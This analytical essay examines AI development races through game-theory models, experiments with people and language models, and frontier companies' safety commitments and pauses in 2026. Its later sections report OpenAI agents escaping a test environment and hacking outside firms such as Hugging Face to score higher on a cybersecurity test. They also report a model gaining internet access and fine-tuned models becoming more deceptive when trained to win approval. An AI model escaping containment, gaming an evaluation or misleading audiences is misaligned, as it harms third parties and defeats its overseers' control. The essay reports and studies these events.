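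In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) vary who races against whom. When developers sit on a regular grid and compete only with their four neighbours, the results barely change. When a few hubs compete with many others while most developers have few rivals, unsafe work becomes less common in the short race's trap but doesn't disappear. This effect almost vanishes if the simulation averages each developer's earnings over its races instead of adding them up, so it seems to depend on the hubs' large total earnings, which lead others to copy them.

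When the simulation forces a few of the best-connected developers to be safe whatever happens, many others also become safe. In the long race, one such developer in a population of 1,000 is usually enough to make everybody safe, even at risk levels where unsafe work is better for everyone in the model. This gives some support to the idea that a prominent company can lead by example. But the result depends on a large population of imitators, and the frontier of AI has only a few companies, any of which might see a leader's caution as a chance to overtake.

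### People racing for a prize

Han and Elias Fernández Domingos tested a version of this race on people for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant played the part of a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round, at the same time as a randomly matched rival. Safe development moved a player one step forward and unsafe development 1.5 steps. The choices also earned points immediately:

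| Player's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The players didn't know when the race would end. It lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split them. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if every round had been unsafe.

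The expected totals for players who never change their choice show which game each group was playing. The last column gives the share of people's choices that were unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe (each) | Only one unsafe: the unsafe one | Only one unsafe: the safe one | Both unsafe (each) | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64% |
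| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56% |

If the maximum risk is below 0.515, being unsafe is the better choice whether the rival is safe or unsafe, and if it is above 0.921, being safe is better in both cases. Between those values, the best choice is to match the rival, so the 60% and 90% groups were both in a stag hunt. The 10% group did not face a social dilemma, because two unsafe players had a slightly higher expected payoff than two safe ones.

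These thresholds assume that players are either always safe or always unsafe, and more flexible strategies change the results. A player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead of someone who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that player wins the prize with less than a 7% chance of a setback. So when players can do this, always being safe is never an equilibrium. When Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, the equilibria at 10% and 60% are unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safely and then copy.

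Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions. People would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, would affect how often they were unsafe. Neither prediction held: the two groups behaved almost identically, and attitude to risk did not predict how often people were unsafe. Even at 90%, people chose unsafe development more than half the time, although a pair that was always safe could expect to earn almost nine times as much as a pair that was always unsafe.

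The 10% group was less safe than the others, but this is weak evidence that people respond to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added the group after seeing the earlier results, and South Africans made up 69% of it but only 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in safety is no longer statistically significant.

The paper's main findings come from looking for other patterns afterwards. The clearest is that people were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. In the fullest analysis, which covers 2,888 decisions, the coefficient for a rival's unsafe choice is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just been safe and was about level with their rival, this multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

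This pattern is weaker in the statistical model the researchers registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and is just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). But the players in each pair were strangers, so some pairs may have been reckless because the players provoked each other early on.

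The finding in the title is less secure. When both players had just been safe, each step of a player's lead has a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so falling one step further behind raises the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. If the model doesn't adjust for the player's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). When the player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the sign reverses, and being ahead is associated with more unsafe play. A player's position in the race is also partly a result of earlier choices, since unsafe moves put a player ahead.

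The rules may explain some of the recklessness of players who were behind. Because only winners could suffer a setback, a player who expected to lose could play unsafe without worrying about one, and earn 2.4 a round instead of 1 against a safe rival. This would make sense even for someone who wasn't afraid of falling behind. A real company in second place has no such protection, because the dangerous systems it builds could still harm it.

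A bigger difference from AGI development is that a setback took away only the unsafe player's earnings, so players had a selfish reason to consider all the danger they created. The AI catastrophe that many people fear would harm both rivals and everyone else. If the risk were shared, players might be more careful because they could ruin a stranger, or less careful because a stranger could ruin them whatever they did. This experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

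It also can't show that competition made people act less safely, because everyone had a rival and the prize for winning never changed. An experiment could test this directly by giving some people no rival, or by letting the loser keep a large part of the prize.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game, each against itself. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People were unsafe 56% of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano.

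Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. This strategy maximises a pair's combined earnings, since two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones at 10% risk. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level of risk, which looks responsible but could also mean that it ignored the risk.

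It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The main test of understanding used a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. A model can therefore produce a plausible series of choices without being able to follow the race, so the seven other models' correctly formatted replies are not enough to establish that they could follow it.

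Details that should not matter sometimes changed the choices. In one test, Pham and colleagues replaced the words for safe and unsafe with the letters P and Q and told several stories about the same game. The story affected play when P meant safe, but not when Q meant safe.

Instructions about character mattered far more. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played. A language model's behavior in a race may therefore depend mostly on the character its user assigns it.

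Two of the language models also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model's rate rose steadily with group size. The models of industry competition differ on whether extra developers add danger, and these results don't settle the question. Each combination of language model, group size and risk had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

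With no instructions about character, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. Playing a risk-loving executive, it was unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues think this reversal may arise because reckless players are more likely to be in the lead, rather than because leading makes them reckless. The human data can't separate these two explanations either.

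### Language models in other dilemmas

Governments and companies may ask language models for advice in a real race, or let them act on their behalf, so the models' behaviour matters even if it is weak evidence about people. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented situations based on a catalogue of AI risks. Another model, GPT-5.1, wrote each situation to fit one of six simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and deploying the weapons quickly, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose quick deployment.

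When each model played both sides, the two players reached the best joint result in 61% of all cases and 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 reached it in 98% of prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-5.2 in 59%, DeepSeek V3.2 in 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is probably out of date, but the differences between them show that the logic of the game doesn't determine what a capable model will do.

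On average, the models cooperated in 57% of stag hunts, only ten percentage points more than in prisoner's dilemmas, although in theory cooperation should be much easier in a stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium. Gemini 3 Flash roughly matched the theory, cooperating in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of stag hunts. GPT-5.2 departed from it, cooperating in only 31% of stag hunts. Making restraint an equilibrium may therefore achieve little if the advisers on both sides are too pessimistic to choose it.

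The story around the game also had a large effect. When the researchers removed it and gave the models only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, where a head-on clash is the worst result for both players, adding numbers to the stories reduced the rate of the best joint results by about 11 percentage points. An official who asks a model to analyse an arms race as a table of payoffs might therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes the same situation in words.

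Cobben and colleagues also tried five remedies on six of the models by describing each remedy in the instructions. A trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised the share of best joint results by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, the share of clashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because a model that was told the other side would give way often pressed ahead.

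The mediator's success is weaker evidence about treaties than it might seem. Language models are trained to follow instructions, so they may follow a recommendation simply because it is in the prompt. Governments are less likely to do as they are told. Each situation was also a single choice with no past or future, whereas the United States and China can watch each other for years.

### Training models to win customers

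Competition can also change what an AI system learns to do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches based on real product descriptions, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. A model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 customers, voters or readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini each chose the version they preferred and explained why.

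In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new items, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the original | Harm measured | Before | After |
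|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm rose in five of these six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. It also rose on the two other measures, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more readers while spreading less disinformation.

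The paper's summary makes the trade-off between performance and honesty look clearer than it was, because it pairs some results from different training methods or models. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the simpler training method and the rise from text feedback. With the simpler method, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The 189% rise in disinformation on social media does come from the same model and method as the 7.5-point gain it is paired with, but it started from a low base, rising from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%.

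El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. Participants preferred Llama's new sales pitches to the old ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which is close to its success rate with the simulated customers. The training therefore worked on human buyers too, though this doesn't show that buyers were responding to the false claims, which appeared in fewer than 3% of the pitches.

Developers who say that competition rewards safety could fairly object that the simulated customers saw only the pitches and couldn't check them against the facts, and that no one returned a product, left a bad review or sued. Askell and colleagues expect such checks, returns, reviews and lawsuits to discipline companies. The experiment is closest to markets in which these forces are weak, such as political advertising, where a voter may never find out that a claim was false.

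The two versions in each training contest came from the same model, so the model changed because it was trained to win approval, not because developers were racing each other. A company with no competitors could train its model the same way. Some of the change may also come from the extra training itself, since the main comparison is with models that had none. Still, the experiment shows how harm can arise without anyone choosing it. A company that rewards its model only for sales may also make it slightly more dishonest, and may not notice if it measures only sales.

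### Acting out the race

Players in the experiments so far usually have two options, but Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI meant for present and future decision-makers, allows many more. Teams play the leaders of AI companies and of governments such as those of the United States and China. They negotiate with each other and decide which research and policies to pursue, while facilitators work out the consequences.

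*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that recurred across 43 games, based on the experience of the facilitators who ran them over four years. Races between teams tended to destabilize the simulated world, and companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments. Teams reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could suddenly change the course of a game.

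The agreements are the most interesting part because the two-option experiments don't allow them. Players who start as rivals can apparently see that they need a deal, and the hard part is making it last. This fits the stag hunt models, but not the idea that competitors race because they can't imagine an alternative.

However, the games are weak evidence of how often real races would go wrong. The findings are facilitators' impressions of recurring patterns, with no comparison group that played under different rules. The designers wrote competition into the game, and players face no real danger when they risk a catastrophe in it. Facilitators also decide much of what happens when a team cheats or a crisis strikes, so an agreement may collapse partly because the facilitator believes such agreements are fragile.

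## What AI companies have done under competition

If the race to AGI is a trap, we would expect companies to say they want to slow down, keep going fast, and ask for a rule that also binds their rivals. The leading AI companies did all three between 2023 and December 2026. Some also paused work in 2026. Their reasons matter, because a company that pauses to fix a fault in its own systems isn't slowing down to make the race safer.

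### Money and mistrust

Financial markets put a high price on the advantage of winning the AI race. Quartz reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Its shares began trading on November 19 after a public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in its leaked prospectus, the company laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

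Investors pay high prices for shares in AI companies because they expect profits years from now. A company that seems to be falling behind can therefore lose funding long before it loses customers, and then it can't buy the computing power it needs to catch up.

Many other people have money at stake too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argues that commercially damaging decisions by the leading developers would probably affect the whole US economy. He thinks the market's reaction gives companies a strong incentive not to slow down, even if they believe they should.

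Altman seems to agree that public shareholders make restraint harder. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he announced in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI kept looking for private funding, so the decision didn't end the pressure from investors.

Mistrust has also brought new companies into the race. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and the two helped to found OpenAI later that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. All these founders had warned that AI could be extremely dangerous, and each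 new company gave the others another competitor.

A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives numbers that might justify such a decision. In this example, a fast race has an 80% chance of ending well if Anthropic wins and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of winning, its participation raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But an extra competitor may also make everyone hurry. If that lowers both chances by more than about 7 percentage points, the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race. The founders of every other laboratory can make the same calculation and treat their own company as the safe one, but they can't all be right about that.

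In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic also makes its rivals safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

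In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and is drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even the "top" is far from safe enough. Amodei's recruiting story is good evidence that rivals copy practices that help them hire people, but it doesn't really answer this objection. Rivals have much less reason to copy a slower pace, since they could lose their position in the race.

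### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023, the leading developers have published frameworks that list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will put in place before going further. Some of these promises depend on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to make one only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

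Anthropic added a similar exception to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. A footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, the company would have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act.

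The reasoning is the same as in the example of Careful and Fast developers, where going Fast adds less danger if the rival is already Fast. But every company can reason this way, so after one of five developers drops its safeguards, the other four can follow one by one, each correctly judging that it adds only a little danger. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but a company can be more careful than a reckless rival and still be reckless. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met its conditions.

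Such exceptions have a reasonable justification. In a stag hunt, a developer does best to match its rival, and a company that says it will do so warns others that cutting corners won't give them a lasting lead. Two companies with the same exception could both stay careful indefinitely, because the exception wouldn't justify either one cutting corners first. Both would still be vulnerable to any third developer that has made no promises.

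Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals were doing, except in an extreme emergency. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company blamed a regulatory climate that had come to put national competitiveness ahead of precaution.

That explanation fits the models well. A company can more easily keep a promise to stop alone if it expects governments to bind its competitors to the same rule before it has to stop. Once Anthropic no longer expected this, the promise could have forced it to stop while others continued. This is probably the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company's explanation was about politics, not new evidence that its AI systems were safe.

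### From a call for brakes to a White House accord

On June 4, 2026, a few months after dropping its promise to stop on its own, Anthropic called for a way to stop jointly with other developers. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, according to Quartz's summary of their post. Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his position to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake pedal. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and the company thought AI might soon be able to design its own successors.

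Clark and Favaro thought that a pause by Anthropic alone would only change who was in the lead, so they wanted several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Katzke and Futerman were more hopeful about verification because large data centres are visible in satellite images. But those images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

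Journalists and analysts usually call the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. Martin uses the term because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Strictly speaking, this is a stag hunt, because assurance would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma. If the companies mean what they say, the race is easier to stop than it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has yet given them the assurance they ask for, so it is hard to know whether they mean it.

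In September, after employees of several laboratories had made a similar appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing down in three steps. In 2023, Amodei had thought that a pause made little sense because models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology with bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and because OpenAI had revealed in July that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment. The agents had hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

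In Amodei's plan, every frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

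His own figures suggest that an agreement among American companies wouldn't be enough. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. But he says democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China without being overtaken, and in November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. They could therefore delay by a year at best. In Gan's main scenario, even a common rule leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe if it can delay takeoff by only a year. Tighter export controls, which Amodei also wants, might lengthen the lead and so allow a longer delay.

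The other companies' leaders responded quickly to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12. According to Berkowitz, Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed.

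These endorsements are weak evidence that the companies would slow down. A developer that has decided to race still benefits if its rivals hold back, so it has as much reason to praise caution in public as an honest developer does. The companies also had a political reason to endorse caution. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may have been their only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI.

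On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should also check it, and an independent committee of the company's board should oversee all three.

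The accord creates no legal requirements and has no penalties, although Trump called it morally binding. It also sets no limit on speed, as Gan points out.

The accord's audits may do little to reassure competitors either. Monitoring supports pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model because each firm can see whether the other has sped up. The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. A company could pass every audit while training as fast as its chips allowed, and its rivals might never find out. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan come closer to the monitoring in the model, because they would check whether a company was keeping its commitments, including any commitment to go slower.

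Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". The text does not rule out future laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which could at least give them a place to negotiate something stronger. On the day of the signing, OpenAI unveiled products designed to make AI more independent, including a new personal assistant. The New York Times reported, as Basu notes, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organizations' systems.

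### Pauses with and without an accident

While OpenAI was launching those products, it was not training its most capable models at all. It had stopped on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). This was one of several occasions in 2026 when a leading developer held something back:

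| When | Company | What it held back | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public release of its Claude Mythos model | The model could find and exploit hidden security flaws |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach four weeks earlier |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained access to the internet |
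| November to January or later | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Anthropic wanted better filters against misuse |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones, for its first 14 days | Amodei wants a similar waiting period in law |

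OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of restraint in the race. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. A company whose models break into other people's systems can expect lawsuits, angry customers and attention from regulators, so self-interest alone gives it good reason to stop and fix the problem. When OpenAI resumed in October, it trained its frontier models without live internet access.

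Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public over safety concerns. This probably prevented some cyberattacks, but a developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. If it does, its lead grows out of public view, and its rivals have more reason to fear that they are falling behind.

The 14-day wait addresses this directly, because it covers research inside the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's November essay, says that Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including several of its most senior capability leads. This may set back its capability work more than the delay in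 pretraining, since those people will no longer be making its models more capable when the delay ends.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted on its own. Based on the models, we would expect this from a company that thinks a wait is worthwhile but fears falling behind its competitors. The gap is only a rough measure of the effect of competition, because Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as experiments and might lengthen its wait later.

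Anthropic's delay in pretraining is the best candidate for a case in which a company held back without an accident forcing it to. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said Anthropic had put it off by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said the delay was not caused by an incident or a credible concern about one, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

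It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend its time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a trick, since Amodei had made the announcement so publicly. Better security also protects Anthropic's property from theft, so the company may benefit from part of the delay. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could help settle the question if it let them see its training plans from before the announcement and publish what they found.

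Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, a week after falling below their offer price of $83. Other news may have helped, and a single day's trading is weak evidence. By contrast, AI stocks fell in September after several companies' leaders had called for a slower pace. In a prisoner's dilemma between developers, slowing down alone should hurt a company more than slowing down together. But many AI stocks belong to companies that sell chips and computing power, which could lose business in a joint slowdown even if the developers were better off. Investors may also have thought that six weeks was too short to matter.

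Amodei disagrees with that last view. He calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's main scenario, arriving a month later reduces a racing lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%, so a six-week delay would reduce it by roughly 4%. The loss could well be smaller, because Anthropic's researchers can do other useful work in the meantime and may make up some of the lost time.

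### Whether rivals followed and progress slowed

As of December 5, five days after Anthropic announced its delay, it is too early to say whether its rivals will respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that a delay might still be worth trying, because a firm that can speed up again may lose little by slowing down first. Anthropic is taking this kind of gamble with a short, public delay that it can end whenever it likes. But that also makes the delay less reassuring to rivals, who know that Anthropic could be back at full speed in January.

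Outside evaluation is an earlier test of whether other companies follow Anthropic's example. On September 12, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and 17 days later five other companies signed an accord that called for outside auditors. Amodei can fairly call the accord a step in his direction, though it gives auditors a narrower role than he had proposed. The companies might have accepted outside checks without Anthropic's example, since the White House organized the accord after a summer of security breaches, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had already published a report on the Hugging Face incident.

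Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, over its longer record, has sometimes done the right thing even when doing so hurt the company and sometimes hasn't, and that at other times circumstances have left it little choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see. That makes it hard for rivals to learn much from any one decision. To convince others of its restraint, a company needs to hold back when everyone can see that it would have gained more by racing.

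There is no sign yet that frontier AI development has slowed. Even Anthropic, the company that has argued most prominently for pacing, had been speeding up as of November. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It estimated that month that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Ortutay reports. METR's researchers thought that much of the increase came from the help of AI.

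In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR analysed OpenAI's records and found an even sharper change there. The error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen text, known as loss, had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

We can't tell from either estimate whether the pauses worked. Both mostly cover months before the pauses began, and OpenAI's August pause affected reinforcement learning, which a measure of pretraining would not capture. But we can use the estimates to compare the pauses with the overall pace of progress. A company that advances at twice last year's rate but stops completely for six weeks will still make about 77% more progress than it did last year. Amodei wrote in September that progress would still seem fast under his plan.

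### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

Some critics think the calls for pacing are a way for large companies to shut out smaller ones. On September 12, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

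Sacks's test is too strict, because a sincere company could fail it. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma wants a rule that binds everyone but won't slow down alone, and a developer in a stag hunt won't slow down if it expects others to race. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would do the same. The test is useful when a company passes it, since a cynical company has little reason to accept a real setback for nothing. Anthropic partly passes with its delay and its transfer of staff to safety work, if these set the company back as much as they appear to.

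The content of the proposed rules is better evidence of motive. Amodei would apply them only to companies at or near the frontier, so they wouldn't burden a small company building products on someone else's model. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with the new rules. An incumbent writing a law to suit itself would normally want to block stricter state laws and gain that protection from liability. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of the essay, strongly agrees with Amodei on both issues.

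Even so, the rules could help the companies that are already ahead. Mandatory testing and embedded evaluators would cost a small company almost as much as a large one, so they would most burden a challenger that had just reached the frontier. Limits on capability would reduce the leaders' advantage by letting followers catch up, but they could also stop anyone from overtaking. Today's leading companies might then share the frontier for longer than they would in an open race.

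A rule that protects incumbents can still make the race safer. In the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having fewer competitors is better. Regulators who want both safety and competition could pay for new entrants' testing, or charge each company for testing according to its revenue.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss when large companies help to set rules that others can't read. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a new voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the framework private and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. A company that hasn't seen the framework can't prepare to meet its terms or check whether they favour the companies at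 the meeting.

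## What individuals want and what their incentives reward

The race is a trap only if the people in it would prefer a slower one. Companies' public statements are weak evidence of that preference, but employees and voters have also stated their own views, and some of them want AI development to go faster.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* is a statement published on July 28, 2026 by 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They wrote that AI capabilities might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control them, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

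Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day. It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter (267) were anonymous. The total later reached 1,386.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate that the early signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the others may have agreed with the statement but not heard about it in time, or not wanted to sign anything. Still, we can't infer from these figures what most employees think.

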